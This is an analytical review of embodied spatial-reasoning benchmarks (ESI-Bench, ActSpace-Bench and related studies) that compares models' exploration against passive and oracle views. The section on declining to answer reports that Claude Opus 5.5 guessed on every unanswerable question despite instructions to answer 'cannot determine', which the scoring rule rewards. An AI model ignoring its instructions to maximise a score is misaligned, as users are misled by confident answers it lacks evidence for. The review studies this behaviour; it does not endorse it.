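On the oracle route, Gemini's average rose by another 17 points. GPT-5's score rose from 64.2% to 90.0% on judging whether two objects are touching, and from 42.5% to 95.0% on working out how to fit several objects into several containers. Hong and colleagues call the main failure "action blindness", in which the model chooses a poor action, gets a poor view, and bases its next action on that view. One agent, asked which of two footballs was larger, backed away, rose, tilted its camera down and then moved forward for the rest of its steps.

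The container result is weaker evidence than it looks. The answer to such a question says which object goes in which container, such as the comic book in the packing box and the onion in the basket. The program that builds these tasks puts each object in the correct container and takes pictures before and after each placement. If the oracle route consists of those pictures, GPT-5 only had to report what they showed. Its 95.0% would then show that it can recognise a solution, and the 52.5-point gap would mostly measure the difficulty of finding one. The touching task is a cleaner test, because the better views show the gap between the objects, or the lack of one, and the model still has to judge whether they touch.

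Memory may also account for some of the gap. On the oracle route the model gets the whole sequence of pictures, but while exploring, according to the published prompt, it gets the current picture and brief summaries of the earlier ones. A model that took all the right steps but summarized one picture poorly would lose marks, and the loss would be wrongly attributed to its actions. *EviSeek* keeps up to five earlier views alongside the current one as the model explores, which should reduce this problem.

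### Tasks that the right views did not fix

In one type of task, the participant must decide whether three objects on the floor form an equilateral triangle, an isosceles triangle or neither. The camera starts near floor level, where any triangle looks much like a line. GPT-5 scored 25.3% from that view and 26.0% both when it explored and on the oracle route, while random guessing would get a third right. People scored 74.3% exploring and 86.3% on the oracle route. GPT-5 did no better exploring than when the oracle route showed it the evidence, so a better exploration policy would not have helped it.

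Scores on the mirror tasks also improved only modestly. One of these tasks shows three identical objects and a reflection and asks which object the reflection belongs to. GPT-5's score rose from 39.8% to 52.3% when it explored, and to 56.8% on the oracle route. In one such item, a model answered that it saw no bottle in the mirror.

Hong and colleagues treat the mirrors as a limit of perception that no choice of action can overcome. That seems right, but these tasks were not much of a test of exploration. People answered between 79% and 95% of them correctly from the starting view, even though annotators were meant to reject any question that could be answered from that view.

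The questions about rooms and routes have a different problem. In one type, the model has to say, for instance, whether an object is in a given region of the building or whether two objects share a region. Each question has two possible answers, and people on the oracle route got only 70.0% right. GPT-5 got 67.5%. When people with the correct views do that badly, the questions or the region boundaries are probably unclear. These tasks are the closest to building a map of a place, so ESI-Bench is less informative about that ability than *Theory of Space* is.

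### People look for the view that could prove them wrong

The human scores come from 28 volunteers, who did surprisingly badly on fixed evidence. Excluding the mirror tasks, where people are far ahead throughout, they led Gemini by about three points from the starting view and eight on the oracle route. When both explored, the lead was 19 points. On some tasks, models did about as well as people once they had the right pictures. For example, GPT-5 scored 96.3% on questions like the chestnut one, against 97.2% for people.

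The agents' routes show part of the reason. One agent, asked whether an object was a cupboard or a piano, guessed cupboard. It moved backward and then left, and said the amount of storage space confirmed its guess, but the object was a piano. A person in doubt would more likely walk around to a side where cupboards and pianos look different.

Hong and colleagues measured three such habits as the share of routes that showed each one.

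| | People | Gemini 3.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the scene from several clearly different viewpoints | 71.8% | 43.5% | 39.2% |
| Reached a view that could separate the competing answers or contradict the first guess | 62.7% | 31.5% | 28.7% |
| Changed the answer after seeing more | 41.3% | 18.9% | 16.4% |

All three figures rise with the length of the route, since anyone who takes more steps has more chances to find a useful view. People gathered more observations before answering, so the table partly reflects how long they kept looking. But longer exploration alone would not close the gap, because Gemini gained little from extra steps after a point. When the researchers varied its step limit from 5 to 50, its score climbed until about 15 to 20 steps, was nearly flat after 30 and dipped slightly beyond 40.

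Models often stopped after a few steps, with high confidence. In one published example, a model stopped at a confidence of 1.0 after deciding which of two boxes was nearer the centre of a table. In another, a model stopped at 0.95 after deciding that a cart and a box were not touching.

The test itself may encourage this. The example commands in the released code set a confidence threshold of 0.9 and a 30-step limit. *ParallelWorld* (2026), a later method built on the same code, ends exploration once the model's confidence passes 0.8 or it has taken 15 steps. If the original runs used their threshold in the same way, exploration ended automatically when a model reported 0.95, whether or not it would have chosen to look again. The model was still overconfident, but the rule would have turned that overconfidence into an early stop. Ren and colleagues' stopping method, which sets its threshold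 using practice questions, was meant to avoid this problem.

### Exact and faulty 3D data

A 3D description of the scene might help a model that has trouble judging depth from pictures. Hong and colleagues gave Gemini a scene graph, which lists the objects and their spatial relations. They made one version from the simulator's exact data and another with VGGT, a neural network that estimates 3D structure from ordinary pictures.

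| Task and condition | Pictures | Scene graph from VGGT | Exact scene graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles, starting view | 27.5 | 9.9 | 70.8 |
| Triangles, exploring | 27.5 | 18.6 | 88.0 |
| Counting objects behind furniture, starting view | 3.3 | 0.0 | 33.3 |
| Counting objects behind furniture, exploring | 10.0 | 13.3 | 83.3 |
| Stacking objects, exploring | 78.7 | 55.1 | 68.5 |
| Naming an object that looks like another, exploring | 68.1 | 76.1 | 74.1 |

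Models nearly solve the triangle task when given exact coordinates, since they only have to compare three distances. If the objects are at (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.43), in metres, each side is about 0.5 m. Supplying the true map had a similar effect in *Theory of Space*.

The estimated data often made Gemini's answers worse. VGGT sometimes split one half-hidden object into several, added nonexistent objects based on scraps of background, or got distances wrong, and Gemini then reasoned from the faulty list as though it were accurate. When exploring, Gemini averaged 51.6% over the ten categories with VGGT's scene graphs, 56.9% with pictures and 68.0% with exact scene graphs. The triangles and the stacking task are better evidence of harm than counting, which Hong and colleagues give as a striking case. The counting gap, 3.3% against 0.0%, is probably one question out of 30, and with exploration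 VGGT came out slightly ahead.

Some of the benefit of exact 3D data may come from its including hidden objects. Gemini correctly counted objects inside closed boxes 60% of the time when given exact scene graphs made from random views, but never when given the same views as pictures. A camera outside a closed box cannot see what is in it, so unless the boxes were often open, the graphs must have included objects that were out of sight.

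### Generated questions in simulated rooms

GPT-4o proposed most of the content of ESI-Bench: the objects, their positions, the camera's starting position, the question, and a correct sequence of actions. A program then built each scene, let the objects settle, and took the answer from the simulator's record. Three people checked every task. About 85% of the proposals passed all the checks, and the researchers discarded the rest. The pass rate ranged from 79% for counting to 91% for rooms and routes.

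Questions from a single generator can share patterns that give answers away, so Hong and colleagues also had people write a matched set. GPT-5, Gemini, both 3D systems and the human participants all scored between 2.7 and 4.4 points lower on the human-written questions. The generated questions therefore seem slightly easier, but not by enough to change the comparisons between conditions. The blind baseline is more of a concern because it averages 37%, and adding the starting view raises that by only six points. On mirrors, slopes, sizes and distances, Gemini scored at most three points higher with the starting view than with the question text alone.

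Some types of task also have few questions. The scores for counting objects behind furniture are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 questions, and the scores for fitting objects into containers suggest 40. With 30 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about nine points. GPT-5's jump from 42.5% to 95.0% is far too large to be chance, but most ten-point differences between models on a single type of task could be.

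Hong and colleagues chose simulation because they needed to know exactly what is in a closed box or how much water a jug holds. They don't claim that scores carry over to real robots. The simulated images lack motion blur and sensor noise, and the actions are high-level commands such as "pick up", so models don't have to handle grip or balance. A model still loses a step if it reaches for something too far away.

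Later papers use only part of the design. *ParallelWorld* uses the starting view and the model's own exploration as baselines, but leaves out the random views and the oracle route. It can therefore show that a method beats a misleading first view, but not how much a perfect explorer would have gained. *EviSeek* reports results on 3,436 questions, even after excluding some, while the original description lists 3,081. The released set has evidently grown since May, so *EviSeek*'s scores and the ones above may not cover the same questions.

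## Separating the search for evidence from reasoning: ActSpace-Bench

ESI-Bench leaves some doubt about why models lose points, because poor memory can look like a poor choice of action. Liu and colleagues designed ActSpace-Bench, published in November 2026, to separate finding evidence from reasoning over it. Some of its questions have no answer that a model could find.

### Moving between photographs

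The rooms come from ARKitScenes and ScanNet++, two collections of indoor scans made by people walking around with a camera and a depth sensor. Liu and colleagues kept the sharp frames from 72 scans and linked each frame to its neighbours. When a model chooses "forward", it jumps to the nearest frame in that direction, typically about 0.3 m away. It can also move backward or sideways, or turn by about 45°. If no frame fits the move, the model stays where it is and still uses one of its 40 steps. A model can choose its own route, but it can't stand anywhere the person scanning the room didn't go, and it can't open or lift anything.

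ActSpace-Bench has 994 questions in 234 episodes. The model gets three to five questions at the start of an episode and answers them together at the end. Some ask for the distance in metres between two objects, or which object is closest to or farthest from another. Others ask where something lies, either relative to the starting view or for a person standing at one object and facing a second. The rest combine direction and distance. Answers in metres can earn partial credit under VSI-Bench's mean relative accuracy metric, and the other questions are multiple choice.

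One episode begins in a kitchen next to a living room. The model has to estimate the distance from the washing machine to the oven (1.1 m) and to the stool (1.7 m), then say which is closer. It also has to say which object would be nearest on the left of someone standing at the stool and facing the washing machine. The fifth question asks where the sofa is relative to the starting view. Liu and colleagues had removed all 11 frames that show the sofa, so the right answer is "cannot determine". GPT-6.1 Terra, an OpenAI model, used all 40 steps, turned a full circle, looked through an archway towards the living room and correctly declined the question. The benchmark has 64 unanswerable questions like this one, all about distances in metres or directions from the start.

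To remove text shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained a random forest on the wording of the questions and deleted questions until the forest beat chance by no more than five points on any question type. Language models that were given no pictures still did much better than chance, presumably because they used general knowledge that the forest lacked. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, scored 44.2% on the answerable questions, where random guessing would score 28.0%.

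### Five sources of views and two gaps

Liu and colleagues ran each model on the same questions in five main conditions, which differ only in the source of the views. The table gives the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and of Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026 in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

| Condition | What the model answers from | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
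| Blind | The questions alone, with no option to decline | 44.1 | 42.1 |
| Random frames | The starting view and 40 random frames, shuffled, without positions | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| Random walk | Every view from 40 random steps, in order, with positions | 70.1 | 61.8 |
| Own exploration | Up to 40 steps of its own choice, with positions | 74.0 | 68.7 |
| Oracle route | Every view on the shortest route that shows all the evidence, in order, with positions | 85.6 | 89.7 |

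The random-walk gap is the model's score when it explores minus its score on the random walk. It is 74.0 − 70.1 = 3.9 points for Opus and 68.7 − 61.8 = 6.9 for Sol. A positive gap suggests that the model chose its views better than chance. The oracle gap, as on ESI-Bench, is the score on the oracle route minus the score when exploring. It is 85.6 − 74.0 = 11.6 points for Opus and 89.7 − 68.7 = 21.0 for Sol. Sol gains more than Opus over a random walk, but it also falls much further short of what it could do with the right views.

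The random walk has a small advantage because it picks only from moves that will succeed, while an exploring model's failed moves count against it. Forty random frames are a much stronger baseline than the walk, at least for Sol, presumably because they are spread over the whole scan while the walk keeps doubling back. None of the six commercial models scored higher by exploring than with the random frames.

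The published human score of 82.5 comes from annotators who answered 196 of the questions using the starting view and the fewest frames that show the evidence, without positions. Sol scored 83.1 when given frames of that kind. The best models therefore roughly match people at reasoning over supplied views, but Liu and colleagues did not measure how well people explore these rooms.

### A different model leads when models explore

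The next table lists all six commercial models in order of their scores when exploring. Its last two columns give the random-walk gap, first as defined above and then with the walk cut down to match the explorer's memory.

| Model | Random frames | Oracle route | Own exploration | Random-walk gap | Gap with matched memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.4 | 85.6 | 74.0 | +3.9 | +12.3 |
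| GPT-6.1 Sol | 82.6 | 89.7 | 68.7 | +6.9 | +25.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.2 | 80.9 | 61.2 | +2.0 | +14.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 76.9 | 86.9 | 55.1 | −6.3 | +17.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53.0 | 75.3 | 45.2 | −10.4 | +2.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 63.3 | 67.5 | 40.3 | −13.7 | −6.2 |

Sol leads on random frames and on the oracle route, and Terra is second on both. When the models explore, Opus leads and Terra drops to fourth, behind Sonnet, which trailed Terra by 12.7 points on random frames. Among the open models, Qwen3.8-27B is best in every condition that supplies images, but two older Qwen models beat it at exploring.

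Most of these scores come from a single run, so small differences mean little. Haiku's score varied by about 2.5 points around its average over three runs, and the gap between Sonnet and the random walk is smaller than that. The order of the top models is more reliable, since the same five models lead at exploring on both ARKitScenes and ScanNet++, in the same order.

The results leave out seven episodes in which even the oracle route takes more than 40 steps. Three open models are also unranked because too many of their runs were incomplete. Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B often ran out of tokens before finishing an answer, and Gemma-4 exceeded its context window in 29.5% of the episodes it explored.

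### What the model still has in view

The random-walk gap understates how well the strong models search, because the two conditions differ in memory. A model answering from the random walk gets every view at once, while an exploring model keeps only the starting view, its last eight frames and a written record of its moves.

Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the walk but showed the models only the starting view and the last eight frames. Sol's score on the walk fell from 61.8 to 43.2, and Opus's from 70.1 to 61.7. The four strongest explorers now scored 12 to 26 points higher when exploring than on the walk, and Terra went from 6.3 points lower to 17.3 points higher. Haiku scored about the same either way, and Luna still scored lower when exploring.

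This control overcorrects, because an exploring model sees every frame as it arrives and can draw conclusions before the frame drops out, while a model answering from the shortened walk never sees the earlier frames. Feeding the random walk to the model one frame at a time, with the same window, would be a fairer test. Without that test, the available results suggest that Opus probably gains between 3.9 and 12.3 points by choosing its own views.

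A more direct measure is how often a model's route showed it all the evidence, regardless of its answer. A random walk finds all the evidence in 36.7% of episodes after 20 steps and in 56.2% after 40. Every commercial model except Luna did significantly better than a random walk of the same length, by up to 33.5 points. Luna took almost as many steps as Sol, but its 38 steps reached only 16 different views. Of the 17 open models, 12 did significantly worse than the random walk because they turned on the spot or moved back and forth between a few frames.

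Memory affects the oracle gap here as it does on ESI-Bench, so Terra's 31.8-point gap reflects both views it never reached and views it reached but did not retain.

The designers chose the eight-frame window, and Sol's score of 82.6 on random frames shows that it can use 41 images at once. Letting an agent keep more frames would probably help but not solve the problem. When La Malfa and colleagues let models keep their whole image history, most still retained fewer of the objects they had seen than when a program stored their map for them.

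### Declining to answer

A single total hides how willing each model is to guess. Liu and colleagues break it down as

S = (1 − u) × AR × Sel + u × Rej

where u is the share of questions that are unanswerable, AR is the share of answerable questions that the model attempts, Sel is its score on those attempts, and Rej is the share of unanswerable questions that it declines. The main results cover 962 questions, 63 of them unanswerable, so u is about 0.066. Sol attempted 87.4% of the answerable questions, scored 81.5% on them and declined 33.3% of the unanswerable ones:

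S = 0.934 × 0.874 × 0.815 + 0.066 × 0.333 = 0.665 + 0.022 = 0.687

Declining every unanswerable question would earn only 6.6 points, and declining an answerable one earns none, so a model that hasn't found the evidence usually scores higher by guessing.

Opus attempted every question, including the unanswerable ones, and scored 79.2% on the answerable ones. Its total score, 0.934 × 0.792 = 0.740, was the highest of any model. In 37.4% of its episodes it wrote that it had not seen an object and answered anyway, as in "table never seen, so Q2 and Q3 are guesses". Even on the oracle route, where the removed object was the only thing missing, it declined just nine of the 63 unanswerable questions. Liu and colleagues call this strategy rational under the total score, but the models were not told the scoring rule, and their instructions were to answer "cannot determine" when they lacked the information.

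Terra did the reverse, declining 53 of the 63 unanswerable questions (84.1%) but also 39.2% of the answerable ones. If it had guessed instead of declining, and had been right on those answerable questions as often as when it was blind (44.2%), it would have gained about 16 points (0.934 × 0.392 × 0.442, where 0.934 is the answerable share of all questions). It would have lost at most the 5.5 points it earned by declining correctly, so its total would have risen from 55.1 to about 66, enough to pass Sonnet.

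The same calculation raises Sol from 68.7 to about 71.5, closing roughly half of the gap to Opus. So part of the change in ranking comes from differences in willingness to guess rather than in exploration.

A high rate of correct refusals doesn't prove good judgment either. GLM-4.6V-Flash, an open model, declined 60.3% of the unanswerable questions, but it also declined about 30% of the answerable ones, whether or not the evidence was in view. Terra came closest to declining only when it lacked the evidence. Sol, Luna and Haiku declined 32% to 42% of the answerable questions whose evidence they never found, and answered the rest.

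How much this matters depends on how often people ask a robot something it can't answer. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, had 50 people write 500 questions about videos of indoor spaces, and judged that 32.4% called for abstention. If u were 0.324 and the models behaved as they do now, Terra would score 63.0, Sol 58.9 and Opus 53.5, reversing their order. The 32.4% figure is a rough guide at best, because many of the questions were ambiguous ("What is on the white cabinet?" when there are several) or matters of taste, whereas the problem in ActSpace-Bench is that an object never comes into view.

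For each of OpenEQA's 1,636 questions, Wu and colleagues also wrote a matching question that a robot should decline to answer. People declined 91.17% of these. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the comparison, declined 42.79%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.04%. Claude models therefore tended to answer such questions even before Opus 5.5.

### Where strong models lose points

Liu and colleagues sorted the answerable questions by whether the model still had the evidence among the pictures in view when it answered, had seen it and lost it, or had missed it altogether.

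Claude models stopped after a median of 11 to 17 steps and never used the whole budget, so Sonnet and Haiku lost most of their points because they had not found the evidence they needed. In one episode, Haiku turned on the spot near the start, never faced the cabinet it needed and answered wrongly after 12 steps. Sonnet started from the same view, turned left and saw the cabinet after one step. Five more left turns showed it a fireplace that another question needed, and it answered correctly after six steps.

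The GPT models usually kept moving until they ran out of steps, and about a third of Sol's and Terra's moves returned to a view they had already seen. Terra lost most of its points on questions for which some of the evidence was no longer among its pictures. It scored 0.776 when all the evidence was still there and 0.258 when some was gone. In the latter case, it declined to answer 71.1% of the questions and scored 0.893 on the rest, so it seldom misremembered. Opus's score fell only slightly when some of the evidence was gone, from 0.872 to 0.832.

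Liu and colleagues tested what Terra and Haiku retained by asking them, at the end of each episode, for the position of every object in the questions.

| Where the object was | Terra gave a position | Median error | Haiku gave a position | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still in view | 91.4% | 0.42 m | 90.8% | 0.50 m |
| Seen, but no longer in view | 14.6% | 1.42 m | 47.2% | 2.06 m |
| Never seen | 18.3% | 1.93 m | 29.7% | 2.39 m |

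Terra gave positions slightly less often for objects it had seen and lost than for objects it had never seen. It still had the written record of its moves, but that record included only the camera's position, not what the camera showed. Haiku's middle row covers only 36 objects because Haiku rarely explored long enough to lose any.

Strong models also make some errors even when they have seen the evidence. Terra had to say where a cutting board was relative to Terra's starting view, and two of its nine pictures showed the board. The correct answer was behind and to the right. In the last picture that showed the board, the camera faced almost backwards, so the board appeared on the left, and Terra answered "back-left". Most of Luna's and Sonnet's direction errors on the oracle route also had one axis right and the other wrong. Opus and Sol got only 3% to 4% of direction questions wrong on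 that route. Nearly all the models underestimated distances, and the oracle route didn't remove this bias.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the strongest models have more to gain from exploring better than from reasoning better over the views they are given. *ROAM-Bench* (Ran, Mo and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt how far that conclusion extends. Its 250 tasks are set in simulated buildings of up to 13 rooms, where an agent can open containers, move objects and retrieve its own earlier pictures. Seven models answered 139 questions again with progressively better evidence, and the reported figures pool their results.

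| What the models answered from | Correct |
|---|---|
| Their own exploration | 45.2% |
| The same, plus every relevant picture from their own route | 49.4% |
| Their own exploration, plus views of the objects taken from other routes | 58.4% |
| Pictures from an ideal route | 64.9% |
| The same pictures with depth and exact camera positions | 77.6% |

Reminding the models of what they had seen added only about four points, perhaps because they could already look up old pictures. Giving them views that included objects they had missed added 13. Adding depth and camera data to the pictures, once the models had all the views they needed, added another 12.7 points.

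Ran and colleagues also automatically checked whether an agent had gathered enough evidence to answer. Among the episodes that passed the stricter checks, Opus still got 34.1% wrong and Sol 31.0%, compared with 4.1% for people. GPT-6 Astra, which Liu and colleagues did not test, got 15.9% wrong. Reasoning over evidence therefore remains a substantial weakness for these models in larger spaces with more varied tasks.

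Sol and Opus also rank in a different order on the two benchmarks. On ROAM-Bench, Sol got 58.8% of the tasks right and Opus 54.4%. Access to old pictures may have helped Sol, though the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Models trained on spatial questions

Seven of the open models in ActSpace-Bench had extra training on spatial or robotics data, and they scored very low. The table compares their scores with those of two general open models. The VSI-Bench scores come from Cai for SenseNova-SI, *Visual Spatial Tuning* (2025) for VST, and *Cambrian-S* for Cambrian-S and InternVL3.5. A dash means those sources have no VSI-Bench score for the version tested here.

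| Model | VSI-Bench | Blind | Oracle route | Own exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseNova-SI-1.1-2B | 63.7 | 35.9 | 31.9 | 31.2 |
| SenseNova-SI-1.2-8B | – | 34.9 | 34.1 | 22.7 |
| SenseNova-SI-1.3-8B | – | 34.1 | 35.1 | 14.4 |
| VST-7B-RL | 61.2 | 36.1 | 34.2 | 31.0 |
| Cambrian-S-7B | 67.5 | 33.2 | 17.2 | 14.7 |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | – | 37.3 | 34.9 | 26.1 |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | – | 34.4 | 25.9 | 31.0 |
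| InternVL3.5-8B (general) | 56.3 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (general) | – | 42.1 | 73.4 | 31.2 |

None of the seven scored more than a point higher on the oracle route than when answering blind, and six scored lower with the evidence than without it. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because the blind score covers only answerable questions while the other columns include the 63 that have no answer. On answerable questions alone, SenseNova-SI-1.3-8B could have scored at most 35.1 / 0.934, or 37.6, on the oracle route. That would be a gain of at most about 3.5 points, still far less than Qwen3.8-27B's 31.

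Unfamiliar kinds of rooms can't explain this, because Cambrian-S was trained on other scans from both collections that ActSpace-Bench uses, and SenseNova-SI's training data also included ScanNet++. But the format was new to them. They had to read a series of pictures interleaved with written positions and answer several questions in one structured reply. A model trained on one question per video may fail at that even if it can reason spatially.

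Size is another possible cause. All seven have eight billion parameters or fewer, and InternVL3.5-8B, which had no special spatial training, did no better on the oracle route. Liu and colleagues didn't test the specialists' base models, so we can't tell from their results whether spatial training helped, hurt or had no effect. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026), which tested spatial reasoning from written descriptions, also found that specialised models, including RoboBrain 2.0, generally did no better than general models of the same size.

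Cambrian-S scored low mainly because it declined to answer more than half of the answerable questions when exploring, and it declined more often when the evidence was in view. Cosmos-Reason1 has a random-walk gap of +6.5, almost as large as Sol's, but it usually answered from the starting view without moving, and it scored below its own blind result. Extra pictures seem to have confused it, so it did better by not collecting any. A positive random-walk gap is evidence of purposeful search only if the model also moves and uses what it sees.

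Qwen3.8-27B has the opposite weakness. It scored 73.4 on the oracle route and 31.2 when it explored, the largest oracle gap of any model in the comparison.

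## Whether passive scores predict active performance

Hong and colleagues found that models do better when they explore, while Zhang and colleagues found in *Theory of Space* that they do worse. The results differ because the two benchmarks supply different passive evidence. The table compares both with ActSpace-Bench, with conditions ordered from no evidence to ideal evidence and the model's own exploration last.

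| Source of the views | *Theory of Space* | ESI-Bench | ActSpace-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not used | Question alone | Question alone |
| A fixed starting view | not used | One view, usually misleading | not used |
| Random choice | not used | 30 views on a random path | 40 random frames, or a 40-step random walk |
| A script that doesn't know the layout | Log of a methodical search | not used | not used |
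| A route planned with knowledge of the scene | not used | Views from a stored correct sequence of actions | Shortest route that shows all the evidence |
| The model itself | Up to 20 steps, with every observation kept | Up to 30 steps, with the current picture and summaries of earlier ones | Up to 40 steps, with the starting view and the last eight frames |

ESI-Bench and *Theory of Space* share no passive condition, so both results can hold for the same model. On ActSpace-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol all scored higher when exploring than on the random walk, but lower than on the ideal route.

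Differences in memory can also affect these comparisons. On ESI-Bench, only the model with random views kept all its pictures, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of exploring. In *Theory of Space*, the exploring models kept everything they had seen, so lost pictures don't explain their lower scores. On ActSpace-Bench, giving the random walk only as much memory as an explorer was enough to reverse the result for GPT-6.1 Terra.

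### Lower scores in the same order

Passive scores can predict which models will explore best, even if every model does worse when it explores. In *Theory of Space*, the five models tested with images rank in the same order whether they explore or read a script's log. Of the six models tested both ways with text, only the top two, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, swap ranks.

Liu and colleagues conclude from ActSpace-Bench that passive performance does not predict active performance, but their scores support a weaker claim. Across the 20 models with usable results, the rank correlation between scores on the passive oracle route and on active exploration is about 0.81, where 1 means that the two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Scores on random frames predict exploration scores about as well. Much of this correlation comes from the difference between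 strong and weak models. Among the 11 models that scored below 45% on the oracle route, the correlation is about 0.03, but most of these models did little better than guessing, so their order may not mean much.

Low passive scores predicted active performance better than high ones did. None of the 11 models with low passive scores scored above 31.2% when exploring, but neither did Qwen3.8-27B, despite its strong result on the oracle route.

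These conditions make it easier for a passive score to predict an active one, because both come from the same questions about the same rooms. A developer choosing a model usually has only its score on some other benchmark, which may predict active performance much less well. For example, Cambrian-S-7B scores 67.5 on VSI-Bench but 14.7 when exploring on ActSpace-Bench.

### Questions and walks on one campus

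Few studies have given the same models both a question-answering test and a separate task that requires action, and those described below cover at most nine models each. *Lost on Campus* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing spatial exploration. The researchers filmed 15 sites around buildings and road junctions at one university and turned the footage into 3D scenes that a program can render from any position.

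In the navigation test, a model receives a picture of a place 5 to 25 metres away and has to get there and stop. It sees the views ahead and to either side. It can move 1 metre, turn by 15° or 45°, or stop, and it has at most 100 moves. Eight models made 1,500 trips each. The same models answered 6,000 questions that a program generated from their trips. Some ask which view would follow from a series of moves, and others ask where the model is on an overhead map.

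Zheng and colleagues report that the models' ranking on the questions broadly matches their ranking by the share of trips that ended within 5 m of the goal, but they give no correlation. Gemini 3 Flash came first on both, with 63.1% on the questions and 49.6% on the trips, and InternVL3.5-8B came last on both, with 41.5% and 13.7%. The question scores are less informative when models score closer together. Qwen3.5-27B averaged about 61% on the questions, two points behind Gemini, but succeeded on only 34.1% of the trips, more than 15 points behind.

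The questions don't test whether a model stops when it reaches the goal. InternVL3.5-8B came within 5 m of the goal at some point on 48.6% of its trips but stopped there on only 13.7%.

Experiments on Qwen3.5-27B give better evidence of a link between passive scores and active performance than the ranking of eight models. Questions about locating a position on an overhead map were the hardest type, with an average score of 39.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. To test whether this weakness affects navigation, Zheng and colleagues gave the model such a map on 150 trips. The plain map raised its success rate by four percentage points, or six trips, which could be chance. A map that also marked the goal and the model's position and heading raised it by ten points.

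Another experiment tested the ability to predict what a move will reveal. At each decision, the model proposed several sequences of moves, and the researchers rendered the view each would produce. The success rate rose from about 37% to 75% when a program picked the sequence that ended nearest the goal, but by less than five points when the model picked after looking at the rendered views. The model was proposing useful moves but couldn't reliably tell which view was closest to the goal. A passive test can detect this failure because it involves reasoning over supplied pictures.

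Success at one stage of an active task doesn't guarantee success at the next either. La Malfa and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon explored and mapped buildings best of the 11 models they tested, but only 60% to 64% of the checkable claims it made to justify its choice of a safe room were correct, the lowest rate of any model. They also measured how often models avoided choosing a room that was clearly worse than another they had entered. When a program kept the map, the open models avoided this mistake in 75% of runs and the commercial models in 64%. But the open models had entered fewer rooms, so they had fewer better rooms to overlook. Choosing at random among the rooms entered would have avoided the mistake in 66% of runs for the open models and 49% for the commercial ones.

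### Questions and robot control

The strongest correlation between question scores and active performance comes from *ManipBench* (2025), a set of multiple-choice questions about the low-level movements involved in handling objects. Models' scores had a correlation of 0.889 with their performance on seven real-world manipulation tasks. The reported p-value of 0.003 implies that the comparison covered eight models. With so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98.

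In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a much less consistent relationship. They turned nine vision-language models into robot controllers by adding a small module that converts each model's output into arm movements, then training the whole system on demonstrations. They tested the controllers in three simulators. In Calvin, each controller attempted sequences of five tasks and was scored on the average number it completed. In SimplerEnv, it made 96 attempts at picking up or stacking objects, and in Libero, it made 500 attempts at ten longer tasks.

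| Original model | Calvin (out of 5) | SimplerEnv | Libero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-2B | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3VL-30B | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 4.06 | 46.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 3.94 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 3.86 | 48.0% | 43.0% |
| PaliGemma-1 | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| PaliGemma-2 | 3.41 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| KosMos-2 | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |

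The models' scores on general visual question answering tracked their results on Calvin closely but had no apparent relation to their results on SimplerEnv or Libero. No single question-answering score could have predicted both Calvin and SimplerEnv results well, because the two simulators rank the models in largely opposite orders (rank correlation about −0.65). Some of that disagreement may be noise, since 96 attempts leave a standard error of about five points. The question-answering scores were also not strictly comparable, because the researchers had to approximate those for PaliGemma and KosMos from different tests.

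In *VLM4VLA*, training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on a large set of spatial questions raised its VSI-Bench performance by about 15%, but a controller built from the trained model did slightly worse on Calvin than one built from the original. Six other kinds of extra training, on data such as pointing tasks and questions about robot videos, didn't improve control either.

The researchers suspect that answering questions and controlling a robot arm depend on different visual details. When they trained Qwen3VL-4B's vision encoder to predict robot actions and then froze it, the success rate on SimplerEnv rose from 27.6% to 45.7%. Training only the language part left the rate at 28.0%.

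ManipBench's questions may have predicted control better because they concern the movements a robot has to choose. In *VLM4VLA*, every model was also trained further on demonstrations, which may have removed some of the differences the questions measured. We can learn little from either study about looking for evidence. The controllers in *VLM4VLA* worked from one current image at a time and had little need to search.

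*BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) compares accuracy on questions about direction with navigation success for ten tasks. The correlation between the two is close to zero. For a restaurant's corner booth, question accuracy was 23.3% and the robot reached the booth 87.5% of the time. For an oven, question accuracy was higher, at 36.7%, but navigation success was only 27.5%. However, one model answered the questions and another did the navigating, so the comparison can't show whether a model's passive score predicts its own navigation.

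Active scores can also be low for reasons unrelated to space. *EmbodiedBench* (2025) has 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments, with separate subsets for spatial awareness, common sense, complex instructions and other abilities. When Deng and colleagues combined their MindCube-trained model with a language model, its scores rose from zero to 15.0% on instructions that needed common sense and from zero to 6.7% on those with complex wording. With a single average over all the tasks, its trouble with the wording would have looked like a failure to navigate.

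### The case for passive tests

Passive tests require far fewer model requests. In *Lost on Campus*, Gemini 3 Flash made an average of 21.7 requests per trip, or about 32,500 for the 1,500 trips, compared with 6,000 to answer all the passive questions once. InternVL3.5-8B wandered more and made about 111,000. On ActSpace-Bench, a model that uses all 40 steps makes 41 requests per episode, most of them with nine images attached, for a total of 333 images. The random-frames condition uses 41 images in one request.

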